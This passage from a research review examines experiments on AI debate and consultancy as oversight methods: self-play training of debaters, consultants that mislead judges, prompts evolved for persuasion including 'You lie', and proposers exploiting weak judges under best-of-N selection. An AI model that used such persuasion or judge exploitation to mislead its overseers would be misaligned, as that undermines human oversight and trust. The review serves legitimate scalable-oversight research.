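They set γ to 7 for debate. Confidences of 80% and 60% give a target of 0.80, while confidences of 51% and 50% give 0.52, so the model learns little from a comparison that was almost a tie. Standard DPO would have treated both pairs alike. The model's own preference has the same form:

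Pθ = σ(β[log(πθ(y0)/πref(y0)) − log(πθ(y1)/πref(y1))]).

Here πθ(y) is the probability the model in training gives speech y, and πref(y) is the probability the original model gave it. Training brings Pθ close to P, and β controls how far the model may drift from the original. A small extra term rewards the model for making the better speech more likely. After one round of training, models that used the size of the judge's preference beat the one trained with standard DPO.

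The researchers ran two training iterations. In the second, they added new debates by the improved model to the earlier data and trained again from the supervised model. They took all their results from checkpoints of this second run.

They also trained the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, on human judges' verdicts and confidence levels for 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts. About 10% of those verdicts were wrong, but the trained judge was more accurate and better calibrated on held-out transcripts than the original GPT-4-Turbo. (A calibrated judge is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident.) The judge's training data included no transcripts from the new debaters. The debaters' rewards depended only on the judge's confidence, so the correct answers played no direct part in the self-play stage.

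### A small gain in accuracy

On 433 test questions, the supervised model won 31% of its debates against the other checkpoints, and the final model won 67%. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when the final model debated itself than when the supervised model did (p < 10^−6). Judge accuracy averaged 77% across all checkpoints.

Measured in Elo points, training improved persuasiveness much more than accuracy. The final model beat the supervised one 82.5% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of about 270 points. At accuracies near 77%, an extra 4 percentage points corresponds to only about 40 more points of advantage for the correct side. Training therefore made the model roughly 290 points stronger when it defended correct answers and 250 points stronger when it defended incorrect ones, so most of the improvement was common to both sides.

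A gain of four percentage points on 433 questions is about 17 questions, which is too few to produce such a small p-value from one debate per question, so the test presumably pools repeated debates or several checkpoints. Pooling reduces the noise in individual verdicts, but it doesn't show how much the gain would vary if the researchers trained the model again. They also trained a separate model for one-turn debates, and judge accuracy rose as that debater got stronger too, which is some reassurance.

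Accuracy rose with debater strength on both easy and hard questions (p < 10^−4 for each). Arnesen and colleagues sorted the questions by letting the supervised model choose which answer to defend. It chose the correct one 66% of the time, and they treated those questions as easy and the rest as hard. On the hard questions, the judge sided with the correct answer in 65.7% of debates, even though the model had chosen the other one. The model had not been trained to answer questions, so its choice is only a rough guide to what it could work out from the story.

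The stronger debaters also used more evidence, with 96% more quoted words in the final model's speeches than in the supervised model's. Debaters that won more often with the trained judge also tended to win more often with an untrained GPT-4o judge, and the correlation between their win rates was 0.98. This makes it unlikely that the debaters had mostly learned to exploit quirks of the judge used to train them, though the test would not reveal weaknesses that both judges share.

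These results count against Radhakrishnan's suggestion that the models were too weak, at least for the debaters, since a model with only 8 billion parameters produced a positive slope. The judge may matter more, because Khan and colleagues had found that weaker judges were worse at telling strong debaters from weak ones, and GPT-4-Turbo was probably a better judge than Claude 2. But the two experiments differed in so many ways that neither explanation is certain.

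### What the opponent contributes

Arnesen and colleagues used three forms of consultancy to find out why debate helps. Single consultancy is the usual form, except that the judge can't ask questions. In ensembled consultancy, the judge evaluates a consultant for each answer separately, and the researchers average the results. If the judge is 80% confident in answer A after hearing its consultant, and 65% confident in answer B after hearing the other, the average favours A, even though each consultant alone would have convinced the judge. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant has seen the other's.

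| | All questions | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate was 9 percentage points more accurate than single consultancy. Double consultancy, in which neither side could answer the other, was 7 points more accurate than single consultancy, so most of the benefit came from hearing the evidence for both answers and comparing it directly.

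Refutation seems to have contributed little. The judge was as accurate on one-turn debates, in which neither debater can respond to the other, as on two-turn debates. The two-turn transcripts contain replies that look like refutations, but either they were not good enough to help or the judge did not use them. This result fits poorly with the original argument for debate, in which the honest side wins because it can expose the flaws in a lie. It also weakens one explanation of the best-of-N results, that the honest debater's rebuttals countered the strengthened case for a false answer, since the honest debater's own quotations may have been enough to counter it.

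The opponent may still matter during training. A one-turn debate and a one-turn double consultancy look identical to the judge, and differ only in whether the model was trained to beat an opponent or to convince the judge without one. Before self-play training, the judge was equally accurate with both. From halfway through training, every debate checkpoint led to higher accuracy than every consultancy checkpoint, and the difference was significant for all but the last consultancy checkpoint. In the two-turn experiments, the consultant used about 70% fewer quotations by the end of training, though this drop was barely significant. In its second speech, 98% of the quoted material repeated the first. Repetition and unsupported claims can persuade a judge who has heard only one side, but are less likely to work when the other side is offering evidence.

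Refutation may still be important in other settings. The debaters were small models with only two turns, and the answer often depended on a passage that either side could quote directly. Finding and explaining a flaw in a long proof may take much more back-and-forth. Arnesen and colleagues also warned that stronger models might learn to confuse the judge with obfuscated arguments.

### Why consultancy no longer got worse

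Khan and colleagues had found that more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. Arnesen and colleagues found no such decline. Their trained consultant convinced the judge about 50% of the time, up from 36%, but they could not distinguish any change in judge accuracy from noise.

In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael, who worked on the newer experiment, attributed the earlier decline to a judge that was far too easy to exploit and sided with the consultant about 90% of the time. In the newer experiment, an untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge sided with consultants 72% of the time even before any consultancy training, although only half of them were right. This was one reason for training a new judge.

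The earlier formula for accuracy in consultancy, 1/2 + p − W, supports this explanation. Since p, the judge's rate of agreement with correct consultants, can't exceed 1, accuracy can't exceed 3/2 − W, where W is the consultant's win rate. A judge who believes 90% of consultants therefore can't be more than 60% accurate. Khan and colleagues measured 54% accuracy with their strongest consultant.

The consultant's win rate had much more room to rise with the calibrated judge. If the judge's accuracy stayed at 68% while the consultant's win rate rose from 36% to 50%, training must have increased the judge's agreement with correct consultants from 54% to 68% and with incorrect ones from 18% to 32%, a gain of 14 percentage points for each.

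The explanation probably accounts for much of the decline, but nobody has isolated it. Arnesen and colleagues changed the consultant and the method of strengthening it as well as the judge. A cleaner test would give the same consultancies to a trusting judge and a calibrated one. Their consultant also stopped improving at a win rate of around 50%, and the maximum possible accuracy falls only above that rate. A consultant that learned to win 80% of the time would limit even this judge to 70% accuracy. In debate, accuracy still rose with stronger debaters after the change of judge, so the rise did not depend on a judge who believed whatever it was told.

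Consultancy is a stand-in for training on human approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied that kind of training more directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Their model, based on Llama-2-7B, chose an answer to a QuALITY question and argued for it with no opponent. They trained it to score highly with a reward model, a program that predicts human approval, then showed its arguments to people who had three minutes and access to the story. With a reward model built for this task, people approved the trained model's answers 6 percentage points more often than the original's, but the answers were hardly more accurate. When both models were wrong, people accepted 41.0% of the original's answers and 65.1% of the trained model's.

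The experiment is less informative about opponents than it seems. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut each story from an average of about 5,000 tokens to about 482. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The model therefore usually had no way to learn the truth, and the reward model could not check its answers because it was given none of the story. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story and switched to a newer Llama model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They tested these changes with only the general-purpose reward model, one of the two in the experiment, and did not repeat the study with people.

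Wen and colleagues replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* that truncation is common in practice and that they had deliberately hidden the story from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long text. That defence is reasonable for the reward model, since the judge in a debate can't see the story either. But a debater can read the story and supply verified quotations, which their model mostly could not do. Their result shows how a model can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate when checkable evidence is missing, but not how much of the problem an opponent would have fixed.

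### Evolving instructions instead of weights

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, strengthened debaters without training them. Their method, DebateQD, evolves a model's instructions for how to argue. A single Qwen 2.5 model, with 7, 32 or 72 billion parameters, played both debaters, judged the debates and wrote the new instructions.

The process began with 35 short prompts, five in each of seven categories. The rationality category included "You use logical deduction to win debates", and the deception category included "You lie". Others appealed to authority, emotion, sympathy or popular opinion. The researchers ran the prompts in a tournament and computed Elo ratings from the judge's verdicts. They discarded the lower-rated half of each category and had the model write replacements based on the rest. They repeated this for 20 generations.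 In the seventh category, which contained deliberately bad strategies, they kept the worst prompts instead, as a control.

Average persuasiveness ratings rose by 100 to 150 points in the first five generations and more slowly afterwards. Excluding the deliberately bad category, the evolved prompts averaged 544 points, compared with 412 for the same number of prompts that a model wrote without selection. By the Elo formula, a typical evolved prompt would beat a typical unselected one about 68% of the time.

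Judge accuracy on new questions also rose with a prompt's rating, with a correlation of 0.89, but this only weakly supports the best-of-N result. Reedi and colleagues reported the correlation for the smallest model and ten questions, and they included the deliberately bad strategies. Prompts that tell a model to be incoherent will get low ratings and probably produce confusing debates, so they could account for much of the correlation. A correlation among only the competent strategies would be more informative.

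The experiment's main contribution is its comparison of two objectives for evolving prompts. The persuasion objective rewarded prompts for winning debates, while the truth objective rated pairs of prompts by how often the judge reached the correct answer after a debate between them. The debates were otherwise the same. The researchers then measured how much accuracy dropped from the questions used for evolution to new ones.

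The drop on new questions was smaller for prompts evolved for persuasion than for prompts evolved for truth in 10 of the 12 combinations of model size and number of questions. The difference was largest for the 7-billion-parameter model with three questions, where the truth prompts lost 11.7 percentage points and the persuasion prompts gained 2.3. With 100 questions, the drop was smaller for persuasion by 0.6 points with the smallest model and 3.2 points with the largest, but smaller for truth by 1.6 points with the middle-sized model.

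Reedi and colleagues took this as evidence that competition produces reasoning that carries over better to new problems. A simpler explanation is that selecting for persuasion never uses the correct answers, so it is less able to fit them to a handful of questions. A strategy can also show no drop and still be inaccurate, if it does equally badly on old and new questions. The more relevant finding for debate is that prompts evolved for persuasion often matched or exceeded the test accuracy of prompts evolved for truth, without needing any correct answers.

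In one example run, with the smallest model and 100 questions, rationality was rated highest for most of the process, but deception overtook it in the last two generations. The evolved deception prompts told debaters to present themselves as the leading authority and to stress that experts agreed with them. Both sides can make such claims equally easily, which is not true of verified quotations. Reedi and colleagues accepted that selecting for persuasion alone can encourage deception and advised against it. They did not report whether the judge became less accurate as deceptive strategies took the lead, so it is unclear whether the extra persuasiveness was still helping the honest side.

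## Stronger debaters whose lead over the judge is in reasoning (2024)

The experiments in which accuracy rose with debater strength had all used the QuALITY stories. Valentine, who worked on the best-of-N experiments with Khan and colleagues, hoped someone would look for the trend on other datasets, even those where debate did no better than the judge alone. In 2024, researchers ran three experiments with a reasoning gap, where the judge sees everything the debaters see. Two showed no clear trend, and the third showed one only after the researcher had trained the judge.

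### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the broadest test. They turned nine datasets into questions with one correct and one incorrect answer, and used 128 questions from each dataset.

| Task type | Datasets | Debaters' lead over the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | QuALITY (stories), BoolQ (Wikipedia articles), GPQA with an expert's explanation of the answer | A text the judge can't see |
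| Closed | MMLU (academic knowledge), GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), PrOntoQA (logic), TruthfulQA (common falsehoods), GPQA (very hard science) | Ability only |
| Multimodal | MMMU (college-level questions with images) | Ability only |

On the hidden-text tasks, a program checked the debaters' quotations, as in the earlier experiments, but there was nothing to quote on the closed tasks. For GSM8K, the two answers were short computer programs. Gemini Pro 1.0 wrote 32 per problem, and the researchers paired one that produced the right number with one that didn't. For PrOntoQA, they made the incorrect answer by negating the statements in a correct chain of reasoning. When a dataset offered several wrong answers, they usually picked one at random, and a random one is easier to rule out than the tempting distractors Khan and colleagues chose.

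In the main experiment, Gemini Pro 1.5 debated itself for three rounds, using best-of-4 to select each argument. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5.

On hidden-text tasks, every judge except Gemma 7B was more accurate with a debate than alone, though none did as well as when it could read the text. On closed tasks, Gemma 7B did better without the debate, as did Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging debaters no more capable than itself. Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference (p = 0.1), and GPT-3.5 did better with the debate (p = 0.037). One p-value of 0.037 among four judges is weak evidence of a benefit. On questions with images, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, debate made no significant difference (p = 0.11).

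Kenton and colleagues thought that Gemma 7B was too weak a judge to make use of a debate, and that Gemini Pro 1.5 had no gap with the debaters to overcome. They therefore gave most weight to the two judges of intermediate strength, and concluded that debate on closed tasks helps slightly or not at all.

### Ratings and accuracy

To see how accuracy changes with debater strength, the researchers rated five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and Gemini Pro 1.5 with best-of-4. Each debater wrote only an opening argument, without seeing its opponent's. Gemini Pro 1.5 judged 512 pairings, drawn equally from the datasets, and Gemini Pro 1.0 was a second judge. The rating formula divided differences by 500 instead of the usual 400, so a 100-point lead meant a 61% chance of winning rather than 64%. The ratings are therefore not directly comparable with those from earlier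 experiments.

On hidden-text tasks, stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts, and the correct-side advantage grew slightly with a debater's overall rating. On closed tasks, debaters differed less in rating, judge accuracy varied less between them, and the correct-side advantage showed no clear trend. In the conference version, Kenton and colleagues wrote that the advantage increased with rating only on the hidden-text tasks. They state in their abstract that stronger debaters increase judge accuracy, but the evidence comes mostly from those tasks. Even on those tasks, the gain was smaller and less consistent than the one Khan and colleagues had found.

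Every debater did better when arguing for the correct answer, especially on closed tasks. But Gemini Pro 1.5 judged closed questions better without a debate, so some of this advantage must come from the judge's existing knowledge.

Best-of-4 raised Gemini Pro 1.5's rating without significantly raising accuracy. In a separate comparison using full debates, turning best-of-4 off did not lower accuracy much. The researchers called this a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, since they used best-of-N as a stand-in for training. However, picking the best of four samples is very light selection, and the experiments could easily have missed a small gain.

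The experiment has two larger weaknesses as a test of the reasoning gap. First, the main judge was at least as capable as every debater, so the debaters varied in strength but never had a lead in reasoning. Second, when Gemini Pro 1.0 was the judge, the results were broadly similar, but only two debaters, the two versions of Gemini Pro 1.5, were clearly more capable than the judge.

The ratings are also noisy. Five debaters make ten pairs, so if the 512 pairings were spread evenly, each pair met about 51 times across all the tasks. A win rate based on 51 debates has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the error is larger when the tasks are separated by type.

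### Letting the model choose its side

In the experiments above, researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend. A model in training would more often defend the answer it thinks is right, and the judge might reward it when it is mistaken. Kenton and colleagues studied this risk with two open protocols. In open consultancy, a single model argues for the answer it prefers. In open debate, one debater, the protagonist, argues for its preferred answer and an opponent argues for the other.

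The researchers reused existing transcripts for this rather than running new debates. They asked Gemini Pro 1.5 each question directly, then treated the debater that had been assigned the model's answer as the protagonist. The model's answer was correct on 88% of hidden-text questions, 84% of closed questions and 71% of multimodal ones.

In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to accept the model's answer when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they accepted correct answers somewhat less often but rejected wrong answers much more often.

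Overall accuracy hides most of this benefit. If a share c of the model's answers are correct, and the judge accepts a share a of the correct ones and rejects a share r of the wrong ones, then

judge accuracy = c·a + (1 − c)·r.

Suppose that c = 0.84, as on the closed tasks, and that a judge in consultancy accepts 90% of the model's answers whether or not they are correct. Its accuracy is 0.84 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.10, or about 77%. Suppose that in debate the judge accepts 82% of the correct answers and rejects 52% of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is again about 77%. But training a model on the debate judge's verdicts would favour correct answers, because that judge accepts 82% of them and 48% of wrong ones, whereas the consultancy judge accepts both at the same rate.

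The measured accuracies are consistent with this. On hidden-text tasks, open consultancy was more accurate overall than open debate. On the other tasks, the two were about equally accurate with the best debate judge, and consultancy was more accurate with weaker judges.

When the protagonist is wrong, its opponent is a copy of the same model defending an answer the model would have rejected. The judge sides with the opponent fairly often, which is a good sign because it means a model can help expose its own mistakes. But the researchers used only Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debater here, so the result doesn't show whether judges accept more or fewer wrong answers as debaters get stronger.

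### A second test on school mathematics

Panickssery, Pallavi Sudhir and Kaunismaa (2024), in *Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems*, looked for the trend only on GSM8K. They generated wrong answers, with supporting proofs, to 100 of its questions and paired them with the correct answers. Seven models competed in a round robin of one-turn debates, which four models judged. The researchers calculated Elo ratings using Kenton and colleagues' method.

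Debate was slightly more accurate than consultancy, but did not consistently beat the judge alone. More persuasive debaters did not make judges more accurate.

The ratings depended heavily on the judge. Here are the debaters' ranks under each one, with 1 as the most persuasive.

| Debater | Llama2-7B judge | Llama3-8B judge | GPT-3.5 Turbo judge | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
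| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama3-8B | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama2-13B | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Llama2-7B | 3 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

Panickssery and colleagues saw some evidence that judges favour models like themselves. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked its own arguments first, Llama2-7B ranked the larger Llama2-13B first, and only the two GPT judges ranked Llama2-7B last. But GPT-4o ranked itself fifth, and the GPT judges ranked Llama3-8B higher than either Llama judge did. Kenton and colleagues had suspected a similar bias when their Gemini judges gave GPT-3.5 lower ratings than its abilities suggested.

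A bigger problem is that the ranks don't follow mathematical ability. GPT-4o was one of the most capable models in the tournament, yet all four judges put it in the bottom three, while three of them ranked the older GPT-3.5 Turbo first or second. Skill at mathematics was therefore not the main thing that made arguments persuasive here. The lack of a trend shows that this kind of persuasiveness did not help the judge, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen if debaters became better at reasoning.

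In a later paper, *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, the same researchers (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) reported that stronger debaters had a larger advantage from honesty. They again used 100 GSM8K questions, with GPT-4o mini as judge. The debaters were two Claude 3.5 models, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. The researchers measured a debater's strength by the score it could expect from the judge, instead of by Elo rating. They measured the advantage of honesty as the debater's score when defending the correct answer minus its score when defending the incorrect one.

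This is weaker evidence than a rise in accuracy with Elo, because the two measures are not independent. Suppose a model debates a copy of itself and the judge gives the correct answer probability p. Under the scoring rule that the researchers used, the honest copy scores −2(1 − p)² and the dishonest copy scores −2p², so the difference is

2p² − 2(1 − p)² = 4p − 2.

The expected score depends on how often the agent would choose each side. The researchers proposed a version in which the agent tends to choose the side that scores better. If p is above one half and the agent always takes that side, its expected score is −2(1 − p)². Both measures rise with p, so they will rise together regardless of how the debates go. Elo ratings largely avoid this problem because they come from matches against other models. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found the same positive relationship when the judge read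 a single argument with no opponent, so it can't be specific to debate. The later result doesn't overturn the earlier one.

### Training the judge

Kenton and colleagues had suggested that debate did so poorly on closed tasks because models may be unfamiliar with judging debates, since companies train and test them mainly on answering questions directly. Fine-tuning the judge might help.

George (2024), in *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, tested debaters whose only lead over the judge was in ability. The judge saw the question, both answers and the debate, and there was no hidden text or program to verify quotations. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, and covered subjects such as mathematics, chemistry, law and history. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the most plausible of the nine wrong options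 for the dishonest side to defend.

Each debate had three turns. George fine-tuned the judges on 500 transcripts labelled with the correct answers. For the baseline, he fine-tuned the same models on the same 500 questions and answers without the debates, because training on the questions alone can improve a judge's answers. He tested each judge on 1,000 other questions, running every debate twice with the order of the debaters swapped.

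| | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 judge | Fine-tuned GPT-4o mini judge |
|---|---|---|
| No debate | 69.2% | 73.0% |
| Debaters of the same model as the judge | 69.75% | 77.65% |
| GPT-4o debaters | 73.15% | 79.25% |
| GPT-4o debaters with best-of-4 | 75.2% | 79.75% |

With GPT-4o debaters at best-of-4, debate raised judge accuracy by 6 to 7 percentage points. For the GPT-3.5 judge, nearly all of the benefit depended on more capable debaters, since debates between copies of GPT-3.5 added only half a point. The GPT-4o mini judge got most of its benefit from debates between copies of itself. Best-of-4 added 2 points for one judge and half a point for the other. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of each accuracy is about 1.4 points, so the gains from best-of-4 may be noise.

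Accuracy also rose with the debaters' Elo ratings when the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 model judged. With the ordinary GPT-3.5 model as judge, no debater raised accuracy above the baseline, although the debaters ranked in a similar order of strength. This comparison is slightly unfair to the ordinary judge, which had not been fine-tuned, while the baseline had. Still, the result agrees with the earlier failures on closed questions and suggests that training the judge was necessary for debate to help here.

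One reader suggested that the trend might come from the judge's training. George had trained this judge on debates by GPT-4o at best-of-4, so it might do worse on debates by weaker models because they were less like its training data, whatever the quality of their arguments. The reader also found the trend less convincing because best-of-4 had raised accuracy but not the debaters' ratings. George replied that the difference in ratings was within the margin of error.

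He also replied that the ratings were about the same with an untrained judge, and that training a separate judge on each debater's own transcripts would give roughly the same graph. If so, unfamiliarity can't explain the trend. But with separately trained judges, the judge changes along with the debater, and stronger debaters may provide better training data. The best test would use a single judge trained on debates of every strength. George tried training on a mixture of debaters from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and got negative results, presumably, he thought, because the judge had learned to ignore the debates. That would make sense if weak debates are mostly uninformative, but the positive trend still depends on judges trained on strong debates.

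### Why the slope was missing on closed questions

One possible explanation is that closed tasks offer no checkable evidence like the verified quotations on QuALITY. George's result suggests this isn't the whole explanation, because accuracy rose with debater strength even though the judge had nothing to verify. Such evidence could still make accuracy rise faster as debaters get stronger.

The judges may also have failed to follow the arguments. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates on closed tasks in which the judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, had reached the wrong verdict. In 11 of the 12 PrOntoQA debates, the judge had made a logical error, and the honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's case. Making the honest debater stronger doesn't help in such a debate if the judge doesn't act on a correct refutation. Of the 12 TruthfulQA debates, only one involved a logical error by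 the judge, and two involved inattention. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had chosen a reading that suited its answer.

Gemini Pro 1.5 was also the debater in those transcripts, so the arguments were within the judge's abilities, but it seems to have been poor at using them. When judges could reason in writing before giving a verdict, their accuracy stayed the same or fell. The researchers suspected that weaker judges were favouring their own reasoning over the debaters' better reasoning. The improvement after fine-tuning in George's experiment supports the same diagnosis. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later paper on code and logic, adds the condition that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

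Another explanation is that the debaters were too similar in strength for a slope to show. In the self-play training on QuALITY, correct-side advantage rose by about 40 points as persuasiveness rose by about 270 Elo points. At that rate, a gap of 50 Elo points between two debaters would change the advantage by about 7 points, which would change an accuracy near 76% by less than 1 percentage point. The five closed datasets together have 640 questions, which gives a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so the experiment by Kenton and colleagues could easily have missed such a small effect.

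But debaters of unequal skill can also get similar ratings on closed tasks if the judge often ignores their arguments. Suppose one debater would beat another 76% of the time, a lead of 200 rating points, if the judge always decided on the arguments. If the judge ignores the arguments on 70% of questions, each debater wins half of those, since each defends the correct answer half the time. The stronger debater's win rate falls to 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 76%, or about 58%, and the measured lead shrinks to about 55 points. The five debaters ranged from Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5, so an inattentive judge is at least as plausible an explanation as nearly equal skill.

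A judge has good reason to ignore the arguments when it can already answer the question. This probably explains much of the result for Gemini Pro 1.5, which did better on closed tasks alone than with a debate. Wrong answers chosen at random would have made those questions easier still. The same explanation is less likely for Llama2-7B on GSM8K, where more persuasive debaters also didn't help, because a small model from 2023 would have struggled with many of the problems. Hard questions alone aren't enough for debate to help, either. The baseline on MMLU-Pro was 69%, which left plenty of room for improvement, but the ordinary GPT-3.5 judge did not get above it.

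If George's trend is real, the data show that a slope doesn't require verified quotations. They also show that hard questions don't make an untrained judge useful. But they can't distinguish a judge who can answer correctly without the debate from one who fails to use the arguments, because in both cases the debaters get similar ratings and the line is flat. It would help to check whether debate changes the judge's verdicts on questions the judge gets wrong alone.

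Kenton and colleagues could have made a more direct comparison, because they used GPQA questions in both a closed task and a hidden-text task, with the same judges. But they reported the ratings by task type, which combined each version of GPQA with other datasets. Analysing GPQA separately would still have been complicated by its hidden text, which was an expert's explanation of the correct answer. This text gave the debaters knowledge as well as something to quote, and nearly all of it favoured the honest side.

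## Optimising proposer and critic separately on code, proof and puzzle tasks (2026)

Researchers before 2026 mostly strengthened both debaters together and measured how often the judge was right. Arcadia Alignment instead strengthened the proposer and critic separately and measured how often the submitted solution was correct. Selecting solutions only for the judge's approval lowered accuracy on programming problems. Adding a critic restored most of the lost accuracy, but making the critic stronger had no detectable effect.

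### Selecting from the last move back to the first

For each question, a debater model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The instructions required the critic to argue that the solution was wrong and the rebuttal to argue that it was right, and forbade both to concede. A weaker model judged every branch of this tree by answering "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was correct. A branch's score was

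J = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)),

where P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities the judge gave to the two words. The researchers treated J as the proposer's chance of winning.

Once every branch has a score, changing a debater's strength takes only arithmetic. The earlier rank formula for best-of-N selection gives the probability that the proposer submits each solution. The same formula works for the critic with the ranking reversed, since lower scores are better for the critic.

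The researchers start the calculation with the last move. For each critique, they apply the best-of-n formula to the rebuttals to get the critique's expected score. They then apply the reversed formula to the critiques of each solution, and the resulting expected score is the solution's value. Finally, they rank the solutions by value and apply the formula to the proposer's choice. Proposer accuracy is the total probability that the proposer submits a correct solution.

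In the tree, a solution's value depends on real critiques of it, so the proposer selects solutions that survive criticism. Khan and colleagues had instead scored each argument against a fixed placeholder for the opponent's reply.

A small tree shows how a stronger critic can change the outcome. Suppose the proposer has two solutions, A (wrong) and B (correct), and each has two possible critiques and no rebuttals. The first critique of A misses the bug and the second finds it.

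| | Score after critique 1 | Score after critique 2 | Value, critic at best-of-1 | Value, critic at best-of-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A (wrong) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.375 |
| Solution B (correct) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

At best-of-1 the critic picks a critique at random, so each solution's value is an average, and A's (0.55) is higher than B's (0.5). At best-of-2 the critic submits the more damaging critique with probability 3/4, because it fails to do so only when both draws miss it. A's value is then 3/4 × 0.2 + 1/4 × 0.9 = 0.375, which is lower than B's, 3/4 × 0.4 + 1/4 × 0.6 = 0.45. A proposer at best-of-2 submits the solution with the higher value with probability 3/4, so strengthening the critic from best-of-1 to best-of-2 raises proposer accuracy from 25% to 75%.

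A best-of-1 proposer picks a solution at random, so its accuracy would be 50% whatever the critic did. A stronger critic can only help by reordering the solutions, which doesn't affect a random pick.

The same selection can also do harm. If A had been the correct solution and the score of 0.2 had come from a false objection that the judge believed, the stronger critic would have lowered accuracy from 75% to 25%.

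### Questions, models and cost

The main experiment used 28 questions. Ten were programming problems from LiveCodeBench, and the rest were ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and theorems from miniF2F. In the ARC puzzles, the solver has to infer the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The proposer had to prove the theorems in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. All three kinds of question have definite answers. The researchers reasoned that if debate can't help on questions like these, it almost certainly won't help on ones that are harder to verify.

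The experiments used only questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6, the main debater, solved in one to four of eight attempts (more than 5% but at most 60%). This leaves room to improve accuracy by selecting among its solutions. If 30% of a model's solutions are correct, a perfect judge would raise accuracy to 51% at best-of-2 and 97% at best-of-10.

The main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, a smaller open model. The researchers also tried two other debaters, GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2, and two other judges, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma4-12B.

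A full tree takes about 52,500 calls to the debater model. With Sonnet 4.6 at Anthropic's discounted batch price, these calls cost roughly $500 per question, while judging cost about $3. At that rate, 28 questions cost around $14,000 for a single debater. Nearly all the calls are for rebuttals, and each further round would multiply the total, so the method is too expensive for long debates.

### Results on the three kinds of question

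The researchers first tested the proposer without a critic, having it submit whichever of its sampled solutions the judge scored highest, and increased the number of samples from 1 to 20 (best-of-1 to best-of-20). On LiveCodeBench, the proposer won more often but its solutions became less accurate. On ARC-AGI, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so the judge's scores must have been a better guide to correctness there than on LiveCodeBench.

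The fall on LiveCodeBench is a familiar problem with best-of-N. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of such methods, notes that if the scoring model is flawed, picking the response it rates highest can make exploitation worse. Earlier work cited in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that performance commonly rises at first as N grows, and then falls. Selection mostly removes obviously bad solutions when there are few draws, but increasingly finds solutions the judge overrates as the number of draws grows.

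Adding a critic reduced this judge exploitation on both LiveCodeBench and Lean. The proposer won less often, but more of the solutions it submitted were correct. The benefit appeared even with a best-of-1 critic. In some cases, accuracy seemed to level off or start to fall at the largest proposer budgets. The researchers read this as a possible early sign of the proposer exploiting the judge despite the critic.

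A rebuttal raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI, but on Lean it lowered accuracy while the proposer's win rate rose. Arcadia Alignment did not explain the difference, which is possibly because a judge can check some rebuttals better than others. On a programming problem, the proposer was instructed to trace its code on the critic's input, and on a puzzle it could point to particular cells in the grid. When defending a Lean proof, the proposer often has to claim that a lemma exists in the Lean library or that a command closes the goal, and a judge that can't run Lean may have to trust the proposer.

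Choosing the best of ten critiques or rebuttals, instead of a random one, made almost no difference to proposer accuracy on any of the three kinds of question.

The same broad pattern appeared with the other debaters and judges, and on 30 questions that the researchers drew at random from those Sonnet 4.6 solved only some of the time. On these random questions, the rebuttal helped more on ARC-AGI. The researchers also let the Qwen judge reason in writing on LiveCodeBench, sampling eight verdicts for each transcript. This raised accuracy when there was no critic, but otherwise changed little. The critic's arguments, which came from a stronger model, seem to have been more useful to the judge than its own extra reasoning.

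### Spending the same tokens on thinking

A debate with a critique and a rebuttal contains much more text than a solution alone, so the improvement could have come from the extra tokens. To test this, the researchers generated new solutions from Sonnet 4.6 with a thinking budget equal to the length of the longest debate transcript, and selected among them using the judge alone.

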